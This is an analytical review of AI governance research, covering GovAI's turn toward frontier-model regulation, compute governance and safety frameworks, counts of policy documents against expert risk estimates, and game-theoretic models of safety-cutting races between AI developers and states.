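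The report reached policymakers quickly. Dozens of news outlets cited it, and in 2019 Ding testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI, as did Helen Toner, another researcher connected with GovAI. By then, Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese writing about AI had more than 6,000 subscribers. This shows that the work got attention, but GovAI doesn't name a law or decision that followed from the report.

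Ding and his colleagues were trying to calm the rivalry they described. In 2018, he, Zwetsloot and Toner warned of "the Dangers of Zero-Sum Thinking" in the title of a review in *Foreign Affairs*. *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, by Ding and Dafoe, is research on competitive structural risk, and GovAI described it in nearly those words. Ding and Dafoe asked what makes an asset important enough to deserve attention from the highest levels of a state. GovAI hoped the answer would steer governments away from the more harmful kinds of industrial rivalry and clarify "the structural pressures that work against global economic liberalism".

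Five of the 17 titles on states from 2018 to 2021 have little to do with AI. They are general studies of international conflict and bargaining, and they cover the credibility of promises and threats, the causes of provocation, reputations for resolve, the balance between attack and defence, and whether women's suffrage makes democracies more peaceful. Dafoe, a political scientist, co-wrote all five, and the number of such papers fell after he gave up the directorship in 2021. Part of the shift away from international relations was therefore probably due to a change of staff rather than to anyone's view of the subject's importance.

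### Control over chips

Research on rivalry became more practical when GovAI took up compute governance, which uses control over AI chips and data centres as a policy tool. In 2019 its researchers Jade Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Dafoe had discussed proposals to use export controls to keep the United States ahead in AI. They argued that such controls have historically been a poor tool for technologies with both civilian and military uses, and at best a niche one. In 2023 GovAI sent the US Department of Commerce comments on its semiconductor controls.

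The main statement of the approach is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. In the abstract that GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reprints, they give four reasons why governments can use compute more easily than data or algorithms:

- It is **detectable**, so an official can find out where a large amount of it is.
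- It is **excludable**, so a government or a seller can keep it from a particular user.
- It is **quantifiable**, so a rule can set a limit in numbers.
- Its **supply chain is extremely concentrated**, so a government has to deal with only a few companies.

They added that some of the policies were much closer to being usable than others. Careless policies could threaten privacy, damage the economy or centralise power. Centralising power is itself a structural risk, since a government that can decide who may train a large model gains power over everyone who wants to build one.

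Heim and Janet Egan worked out one application in detail, proposing that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should have to know who their customers are, as banks do. GovAI reported that the US government was exploring such measures. Egan and Heim also advised on what it means for export controls if customers can rent chips through the cloud that they aren't allowed to buy. GovAI credits Heim's work with shaping policy in both the United States and Britain. That assessment may be generous, since GovAI was his employer and he was leaving, but the subjects he wrote about did become regulated.

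Heim co-wrote seven of the eight compute titles in the 2023 report. He had joined GovAI as a fellow with little experience, became a leading figure in the field within two years, and left for the research organisation RAND. The next report has one new title on compute, which he also co-wrote. His recruitment largely accounts for the table's compute column, as Korinek's and Manning's does for economics. The columns therefore reflect whom GovAI happened to find as well as a collective judgement about which risks matter most.

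Compute governance applies to more than one kind of risk. A government could use it to hold back a rival, which might intensify a race, to check that a rival is keeping an agreement to slow down, or to find out who is training a dangerous model. It is much less useful against slow structural risk. Limits on the largest training runs might delay the automation of work, but once a model exists, replacing a clerk with it takes only a small amount of ordinary computing.

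### Regulation of frontier AI

GovAI's best-known paper on regulation is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors. They argued that frontier models pose three problems for a regulator. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what its model can do. Once a model is in use, it is hard to prevent every kind of misuse. It is also hard to stop the abilities from spreading, for instance when others copy or reproduce the model.

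The paper called industry self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would have to help create safety standards and make sure companies follow them. The options it considered were giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers and requiring a licence for frontier models. It also proposed an initial set of standards.

All three problems concern what a model can do and who might misuse it. A reader could accept all three without believing that competition between developers or the automation of work was dangerous. But the remedy does bear on competitive structural risk, because if every developer must meet the same standard, a company that takes safety seriously is no longer at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. Licensing doesn't similarly address slow structural risk, since a model can pass every safety test and still replace the employees of the companies that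 use it.

Policymakers took up the paper quickly. Expert witnesses cited it in testimony to both houses of the US Congress, as did the interim international scientific report on AI safety, which governments had commissioned. GovAI described it as one of the earliest and most thorough cases for regulating frontier systems. A companion report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues examined whether companies should release the most capable models for anyone to download. It concluded that openness had brought large net benefits in the past, but that the risks might outweigh the benefits for some models likely to appear soon. This report came up in the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and became the basis for a report by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

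GovAI's later work on regulation became more technical. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked how specific a legal requirement should be. A law can require AI systems to be safe and secure, or prescribe the exact test a developer must run. They recommended choosing a point between the two for each requirement, and changing it over time. In 2025 others at GovAI wrote about companies that modify someone else's model, and about whether a regulator should supervise AI developers continuously. Anderljung later served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act.

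### Tests and company safety frameworks

In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued for testing models, because rules about dangerous models are of little use unless someone can tell which models are dangerous. In the same year, Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading companies should do. Agreement was high. For example, 98 per cent supported red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and safety restrictions on how people use models. GovAI says that officials in the EU and Britain shared the results widely.

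The companies then promised governments much of what the researchers had been asking for. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing their models for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do if they find any. GovAI's researchers commented on several companies' drafts and wrote a rubric for grading the finished documents. They also held a conference on safety frameworks with the British government's AI Security Institute, where speakers presented 51 papers.

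They and the institute also studied safety cases, a practice borrowed from other dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The first template they published was for a "cyber inability argument", in which a developer shows that its model isn't good enough at hacking to raise the risk much. Such arguments get harder to make as models improve.

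By 2025 some researchers were quantifying the danger. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti combined historical cases, expert estimates and forecasts in a simple model to estimate what a company's test results imply about the chance of an attack. If AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.15 per cent to 1 per cent. That increase would mean an expected 12,000 additional deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar central estimates, though with considerable uncertainty.

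Nobody at GovAI published an estimate of this kind for slow structural risk, and it isn't obvious how anyone would. Righetti could start from a test of one model and trace the steps to a single attacker. An estimate of workers' lost bargaining power couldn't start that way, because the loss depends on how thousands of employers respond to many models over many years. A safety framework can require a company to hold back a model that helps to make a virus, but it has no equivalent threshold for how well a model does office work.

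In a 2024 article for GovAI, Manning described "automation evaluations", which test how well AI systems can do people's jobs. The tests are meant to help policymakers foresee changes in the labour market, and wouldn't stop a company from releasing a system.

Safety frameworks bear on competitive structural risk because some allow companies to relax their precautions if a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model without them. In GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Sophie Williams and colleagues analysed these clauses and raised concerns about them. A single company's caution achieves less once a similarly dangerous model is available, so it has a reason to relax its precautions. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is the kind of pressure Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind.

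### AI agents and the plans for 2026

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) divides the year's research into six workstreams: risk management, threat modelling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulatory design for frontier AI, and agent governance. Risk management, threat modelling and regulatory design are about the dangers of frontier models and how companies and regulators should handle them. Economics had become slightly more prominent since the previous report, which called it an "emerging" area and used "core" only for compute governance and for the management and regulation of frontier AI.

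Agent governance was the fastest-growing subject, with seven titles in 2025 after one in each of the two previous reports. An AI agent is a system that can carry out multi-step tasks, such as making phone calls or buying goods, with little supervision. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues argued that making each agent safe will not be enough, because agents must also deal with laws, companies, people and one another. If a user tells an agent to do something illegal, alignment techniques can't assure those it deals with that a human will be held responsible.

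"Infrastructure for AI Agents" (2025) proposed shared technical systems, outside the agents themselves, that would link an agent's actions to a responsible person, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. It compared these systems to the protocols that make it safe to send a credit card number over the internet. The paper is one of the clearest cases of governance research on risk from interactions as well as from single systems, though its examples are more about accountability and fraud-like harms than about people losing economic or political influence.

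The workstream on US policy covered jobs and national competitiveness. GovAI's researchers suggested ways for the US Department of Labor to measure AI's effects on work, a task the government's AI Action Plan had given it. Amelia Michael compared the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates and found little difference overall, partly because American energy was cheaper. American companies therefore probably had other reasons for wanting to build in the Emirates, such as subsidies or a wish to hedge against delays at home.

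For 2026, GovAI planned to enlarge its economics team and study how workers cope with disruption. It also wanted to start work on how states use AI, including for military purposes, on the automation of AI research, and on AI resilience, or society's ability to handle AI's harmful effects. Its threat modellers intended to publish on cybercrime, computer worms, chemical weapons and attacks on the electrical grid. Much of its risk management work would aim to help companies comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU.

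The work GovAI has featured on its website in 2026 follows these plans fairly closely. It includes an index of how well workers in different occupations could adapt to losing their jobs, a piece on the control problems an intelligence explosion would cause, and an analysis of changes to the safety framework of the AI company Anthropic. Research on slow structural risk was thus growing, but GovAI still put more effort into studying dangerous models.

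*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, was a precursor to the idea of resilience. They argued that controlling which AI systems exist would become less practical as the number of developers grew, so society must also adapt to harmful uses. Their framework covers ways to avoid such uses, defend against them and remedy the damage. It could have included lost wages and weakened democracies, but GovAI's summary gives only examples of misuse and accidents, namely election interference, cyberterrorism and failures to control an AI system.

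### When the turn came, and why

The turn is clear in GovAI's publications from 2023, but it began earlier. In January 2022 GovAI published an article about the trend towards large models with many abilities and companies' difficulty in deciding how to share them. In August, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it announced that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do "in the next few years" to prepare the world for advanced AI. Public excitement about chatbots therefore can't have started the turn, though it surely hastened it. *Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July 2023.

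One cause was the change in the technology. When the most impressive systems played board games, regulators had little to regulate, and research on history and strategy made sense. Once a handful of identifiable companies were making general-purpose models, governance researchers had something to write rules about.

GovAI also left Oxford. In its review of 2021, it wrote that independence had made it more flexible in hiring, raising money and developing programmes. It planned to do more policy work and to help connect research with government. It still described its mission then as building a global research community. By the 2023 report, the mission was to help key institutions make better decisions, and in 2025 it was to help decision-makers navigate the transition to advanced AI.

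Ben Garfinkel, who had succeeded Dafoe as director, wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly, awakened" in 2023 to the possibility that AI could transform the world. Governments and companies felt pressure to act, but there were few concrete proposals. Britain held the first global summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models, the United States issued a long executive order, and the EU was finishing its AI Act. GovAI advised on all of these and lent staff to the British government.

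An organisation that judges its success by the decisions it improves will tend to study subjects on which somebody is about to decide, which in 2023 meant frontier models. Slow structural risk seldom has such a decision-maker, because no ministry or company is responsible for the declining influence of people in general. By contrast, once the US Department of Labor had a mandate to measure AI's effects on jobs, GovAI produced research to help it.

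This explanation comes largely from GovAI's own accounts. Annual reports also serve to attract donors, so they naturally present a change of direction as a response to the world's needs. Demand also can't explain why economics was such a small part of the research before 2022, when few governments were asking GovAI for anything. GovAI's main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, had its own priorities, but nothing in the reports shows that it asked for the change.

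### Is GovAI typical?

The research group most comparable to GovAI is the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), at GovAI's former university. Its year-end newsletter listed nine publications in five areas: frontier AI regulation, technical governance, international governance, China, and the social impact of new technologies. GovAI also works on the first three. The social impact area could cover a good deal of slow structural risk, but it was one of five.

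AIGI and GovAI are too closely connected for one to serve as a check on the other. The works AIGI displayed from 2023 and 2024 included papers on cloud providers, outside researchers' access to models, the certification of civilian AI, open technical problems and international scientific assessments, and all five are also on GovAI's lists. One of AIGI's researchers was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU code that Anderljung worked on.

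GovAI's 2025 list has no title classified mainly as international relations, but between late 2025 and mid-2026 AIGI published a blueprint for several countries to develop advanced AI together and a study of Europe's place in the geopolitics of AI. So researchers have not dropped international relations, and GovAI's numbers alone overstate the decline. AIGI's list adds much less on jobs and political influence. The closest title is a framework for sharing AI's benefits, which appears alongside papers on risk management, chip verification and model auditing.

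The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, concentrated on national security from the start. GovAI's early reports list some of CSET's papers because the two organizations shared researchers. Zwetsloot, one of the two originators of structural risk, went on to co-write four of these papers between 2019 and 2021. They are about keeping foreign AI specialists in the United States, training more American ones, staffing the chip industry, and visa restrictions on Chinese students. In these papers, "workforce" means the people who build AI, and the concern is how a country can get enough of them. Because the papers were selected through shared authors, they can't represent everything CSET published.

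Cambridge has two centres in the field. One is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the other is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. GovAI's early lists include two papers that their researchers co-wrote, one on whether the world needs a central international body for AI and one on the supposed conflict between near-term and long-term concerns. Jess Whittlestone, who wrote the second with Carina Prunkl of Oxford, later helped Clarke clarify what structural risk means. The Cambridge work that GovAI listed is more about institutions and concepts than about frontier models, although Whittlestone also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

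The centres also share some leaders. In 2025 GovAI's board included Toner, by then CSET's interim director, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI programme at Cambridge. Agreement between these organisations about what to study is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. A few dozen people who read one another's drafts, sit on one another's boards and write papers together can all overlook a subject without any of them deciding that it doesn't matter.

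## What do counts of papers and policy documents show?

The main research centres in AI governance are too closely connected for their publication lists to represent the whole field. Several teams have counted much larger collections, including thousands of papers from companies and universities and hundreds of laws, bills and official guidelines. They found that US federal documents about AI rarely mention inequality or concentrated power, although experts consider both serious dangers. It is harder to tell whether researchers neglected the same risks, because none of the counts has a category for slow structural risk.

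### Papers from companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Each paper had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "governance" to find the research on safety and reliability, then had a language model check the results. This left 1,178 papers, which the model sorted into eight categories, including alignment, testing, and policy and governance.

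A few companies had more influence on this research than the universities, which published more than twice as many papers on generative AI. The companies' papers attracted about 120,000 citations and the universities' about 79,000. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and left most of the work on ethics and bias to the universities.

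Strauss and colleagues were most worried about how little research dealt with AI in everyday use. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' covered topics that Strauss and colleagues considered high-stakes, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, and they come from a keyword search. The finance search accepted any paper with "finance" or "financial" in its title or abstract, so a paper on a better tool for bankers would count. Only 18 per cent of the papers it found were safety research.

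None of the search terms refers to job loss, wages, inequality or concentrated power. The nearest are "hiring" and "recruiting", which are grouped with advertising under commercial uses. A paper on how language models weaken workers' bargaining power would count only if it contained one of the search terms. The low shares are therefore evidence that researchers neglected AI in use, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how much researchers studied slow structural risk.

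The sample also covers technical research better than policy research. Strauss and colleagues use "AI governance research" to mean technical and applied work on making AI safe and reliable, and they did not sample GovAI or the other centres that specialise in policy. They included everything that OpenAI and Anthropic published as research on their own websites, but included papers from other sources only if they mentioned a term like "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". The sample would therefore usually miss a university economist's general study of automation.

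Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger, but they don't test either explanation. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had similarly objected to looking only at the last step in a chain of causes.

### Laws, bills and official guidance

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues counted policy documents instead of papers. They work at the MIT AI Risk Initiative and at CSET, a Georgetown think tank that maintains AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. Their pilot covered more than 950 documents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's 2026 update, published under the same title, covered more than 1,000.

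A language model scored every document on each of 24 types of risk. A document got 1 if it didn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it described specific measures in some detail. The team chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The *MIT AI Governance Map*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online version of the results, describes the findings as indicative and a fuller validation as still under way.

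The risks that appeared in the most documents were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Power centralization and the "economic and cultural devaluation" of human effort were among the five that appeared in the fewest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that documents concentrate on risks that fit established legal concepts or already have technical and legal remedies.

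According to an earlier version of the map, the model misapplied the "governance failure" category so badly that its high rank is unreliable. The model also tended to record coverage wherever a document used governance language. This second error would inflate the counts, so it can't explain why power centralization scored so low.

Most of the documents come from the US federal government, so *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines those separately. It uses the same scores for 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Nearly half mention security weaknesses in AI systems, and 38 per cent mention unreliable systems. Inequality and worse jobs are mentioned in 5 per cent, power centralization in 3 per cent, and the devaluation of human effort in 2 per cent.

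The few mentions are also brief. Only one of the 21 documents that mention power centralization describes specific measures against it, and none of the 16 that mention the devaluation of human effort describes specific measures against that.

Competitive structural risk received much more coverage. "Competitive dynamics", which means races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems, appears in 251 documents, or 37 per cent, though only 41 of them cover it in detail. Even these figures may be too high, because some federal documents urge the country to stay ahead of its rivals, and a model that overdetects coverage might count a document that encourages the race as one that discusses its risks.

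Hung and colleagues suggest that socioeconomic risks get little attention because they raise questions about who should gain and lose, which are hard to agree on. They think the gaps tend to appear where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. Slow structural risk comes close to fitting this description.

But AGORA generally leaves out laws that don't deal specifically with AI. Governments usually tackle inequality and monopoly through tax, labour and competition law, most of which was written without AI in mind. So there may be plenty of law on these subjects even if AGORA has few documents about them. A failed bill also counts as much as a major executive order.

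A smaller exercise that included European law had a similar result to MIT's, though the scores are one person's and appeared in a forum post. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, policies and other instruments on 29 types of risk, from 0 if the instrument ignored the risk to 3 if it included enforceable provisions. The average was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. Only 2 per cent of the scores were 3s, nearly all for the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. Franklin also points out that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration, so companies' voluntary commitments are unlikely to address that risk.

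### What experts feared and what the documents cover

The low counts would matter less if inequality and concentrated power were minor risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years, rating only the risks they said they knew about. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

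The experts put the chance of catastrophe from power centralization at 18 per cent if governments and companies took no new measures. They put it at about 21 per cent for dangerous capabilities, about 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17 per cent for competitive dynamics. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the risks reliably. The experts then estimated the chances again, assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

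The table compares these second estimates with the federal documents that Hung and colleagues counted.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with practical measures | Federal documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 38 | 2 |
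| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralization | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| Misaligned AI | 9% | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive dynamics | 7% | 251 | 41 |

The risk of weapons and cyberattacks has two possible counts because Hung and colleagues swap its description with that of fraud in an appendix.

Coverage doesn't follow the experts' estimates. The experts rated power centralization almost as dangerous as dangerous capabilities, but about six times as many documents mention dangerous capabilities. Forty documents cover dangerous capabilities in detail, while only one does so for power centralization. Competitive dynamics has the most mentions and the lowest estimate of the seven.

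The experts also expected practical measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points, and from power centralization by about 7. This difference fits the idea that identifiable rivals can at least negotiate. One expert suggested that developers could calm the race by forming a mutual insurance company to police one another. Another called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

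Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards on models can't resolve such structural problems, which should be handled through competition policy, labour protection and other institutions rather than by developers' safety teams. Shah took a similar view in 2020.

The estimates may be unreliable because the experts were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Ordinary job losses can also count as a catastrophe under the financial threshold. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a $100,000 salary for a year, the losses would reach $100 billion, even if AI was making society as a whole better off. So the 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment is not an estimate of the chance that people permanently lose their economic influence.

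The survey probably also understates slow structural risk for other reasons. Its five-year horizon leaves out most of a process that could take decades. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it may be easier to imagine a security disaster reaching their thresholds than a gradual social change, which could have distorted the comparison.

### Broad categories

Of the 24 risks, "loss of human agency and autonomy" is the closest to gradual disempowerment. It covers people handing important decisions to AI systems, losing the ability to shape their own lives, or becoming mentally weaker. Hung and colleagues counted 64 federal documents that mention it and 16 that cover it in detail, more than for any other risk that resembles slow structural risk.

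The experts' comments show that this category covers very different concerns. One expert justified a high rating by pointing to suicides linked to people's reliance on AI for companionship or therapy. Another gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, citing gradual disempowerment and the locking-in of values. A third expected the risk to be highly neglected over the next five years, even though those years might offer the best opportunities to prevent the worst outcomes. A document about any of these concerns could be among the 64.

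The inequality category has the same problem. It includes jobs lost to automation, worse jobs, and workers' exploitative dependence on their employers. A document about clerks who need retraining would count as much as one about workers who lose political influence along with their wages.

Policy documents are also a poor guide to what researchers study. Misaligned AI appears in only 38 federal documents, about as many as the 36 that mention inequality, even though alignment was one of the two largest areas of safety research at the companies that Strauss and colleagues examined. The small number of federal documents on inequality therefore doesn't show that researchers neglected it too.

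### Academic research on AI governance

Reviews of academic papers should be a better check, since they count research directly. For *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues searched Web of Science, a large index of scholarly publications, in October 2024. They found more than 220,000 papers on AI, of which about 6,000 also mentioned governance or regulation. They then looked for research on the kinds of system the EU's AI Act bans or treats as high-risk, and kept 510 papers after reading titles and abstracts.

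The largest group, with 186 papers, was about education and training, and another 64 papers were about managing workers. The most prominent themes overall were ethics, privacy and generative AI such as ChatGPT. Academic research on AI governance, broadly defined, therefore has very different priorities from GovAI, whose list includes many papers on frontier models and chips.

But the review borrowed its categories from a law about particular uses of AI. In that law, worker management means employers using AI to recruit or supervise people, so it doesn't cover an employer who replaces a whole department with software. The review also combined several of the law's categories, so the search for papers on elections and voting came under "predictive policing". A method like this could easily miss research on how automation weakens citizens' influence over the state, or put it in a category where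 readers wouldn't expect to find it.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, report an even larger literature of more than 8,000 papers on AI governance by the end of 2025. Their definition is broad enough to include defences against inputs designed to fool a model, which most people would call computer security. They divide the subject into the reliability of the model, the harm it does in use, and a third group that combines socioeconomic effects with legal duties and accountability. The total shows how loosely people use the phrase "AI governance", but it doesn't measure how many of the papers are about slow structural risk.

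The Delphi study is more useful here because its 272 experts listed the risks they knew about. Of these experts, 127 claimed expertise in the loss of human agency, 125 in misaligned AI and 120 in dangerous capabilities. Power centralization was listed by 80 and inequality by 66, compared with 68 for competitive dynamics. So by late 2025, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about risks close to slow structural risk were not scarce. However, the experts could list any number of risks, and they didn't need to have published on a risk to claim expertise in it.

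## How thoroughly were races between companies and states studied?

Researchers have studied structural risk from competition. Three of them published a mathematical model of an AI race in 2013, five years before Dafoe's agenda. Others have since studied races between states, cooperation between companies and the behaviour of groups of AI agents. Most of the work on races is theory, and much of it comes from Dafoe and a few regular co-authors.

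### How rivalry lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- **µ** measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by skimping on safety.
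- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another team.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

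In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, since the winner's identity matters only if the AI turns out safe. The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

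s = µ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if µ is at least e × n. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

If two bitter rivals, with µ at 0.5 and e at 1, both start with a safety level of 0.5, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by two percentage points. A win is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.01 from the better odds and loses only 0.005 from the lower safety. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.25, where the gain from a further cut would equal the loss.

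By then the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, so neither has gained any advantage, but the race is now worth only 0.125 to each, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete safety.

Less enmity makes a large difference. The table gives the results for two teams with µ at 0.5. It also includes the two other cases that Armstrong and colleagues solved, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which each team knows everyone's.

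| Enmity (e) | Safety each team chooses if nobody knows any capability | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More competitors usually increase the danger too. With enmity at 0.5 and no information, five teams choose a safety level of 0.2, while two teams choose 0.5.

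*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) further examined how information affects safety in races. In its model, making every state's capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each state to know only its own. Some states discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less, although others discover that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Public information is not safer when the race is very decisive, meaning that even a small lead makes victory much more likely.

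Armstrong and his co-authors suggested ways to reduce enmity, such as sharing discoveries or merging projects. They did not try to measure enmity or µ for any real group of developers, so we can use their model to explain why a race might be dangerous but not to estimate how dangerous a particular one is.

### When safer technology makes a race riskier

In the 2013 model, the teams choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds the option for two rival states to wait until they understand the technology better.

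Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Powerful versions are more likely to win the race and also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1.

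Making the powerful version safer may not reduce the total risk, because it also makes deploying that version more attractive, an effect known as risk compensation. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. Both states can hold back if each attempt with the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, but both deploy it at once if that risk is below about 17 per cent.

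In the model, with the paper's settings, cutting the risk of a single attempt from 25 to 15 per cent raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 16 per cent. Before the improvement, both states wait. They take a risk only if the one behind catches up, and then they use the weaker version. After the improvement, the leader deploys its most powerful version immediately. Further improvements do reduce the chance of disaster, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version they have.

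Stafford and colleagues suggested that researchers who work on weapons safety should sometimes share results only once the research has removed most of the danger. Armies have held back from fully autonomous weapons partly for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial advance in safety might persuade governments to field them while large risks remain. If enmity between states is high, however, they may already be deploying their riskiest technology, so any improvement in its safety helps.

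Safety research would probably seldom backfire like this, judging by a related model that the same three researchers built with Paolo Bova and Nicholas Emery-Xu. Modeling Cooperation, the group that turned this second model into an interactive tool, explained in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can eliminate the benefit of a safety breakthrough. But total risk rises in the model only under restrictive assumptions, and the group called that outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

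The working paper's other main result is that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, provided that enmity is high and the state that is behind has good enough technology to have a real chance of winning. Such a laggard takes risks, and the leader may take risks too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. A laggard with little chance of winning tends to give up, and the risk is then often lowest.

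More enmity never makes the race safer. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, considers one remedy, a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

This work also bears on a debate in the comments on Dafoe's 2020 essay about whether competition erodes safety. The reader who cited baby products and cars argued that it does so only when the harm falls on third parties. Another commenter objected that carmakers took decades to fit seat belts as standard. The first replied that the market had provided the low level of safety customers wanted, since only 2 per cent of Ford buyers paid $27 for optional seat belts.

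Dafoe's answer was that a race harms the competitors even if nobody else is affected, because whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe checked this by changing their model so that a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, and both main results held. Harm to third parties makes a race worse, but the results don't depend on it. The reader's examples differ because a family that buys a safe car does not make its neighbour lose anything.

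### Cooperation between companies

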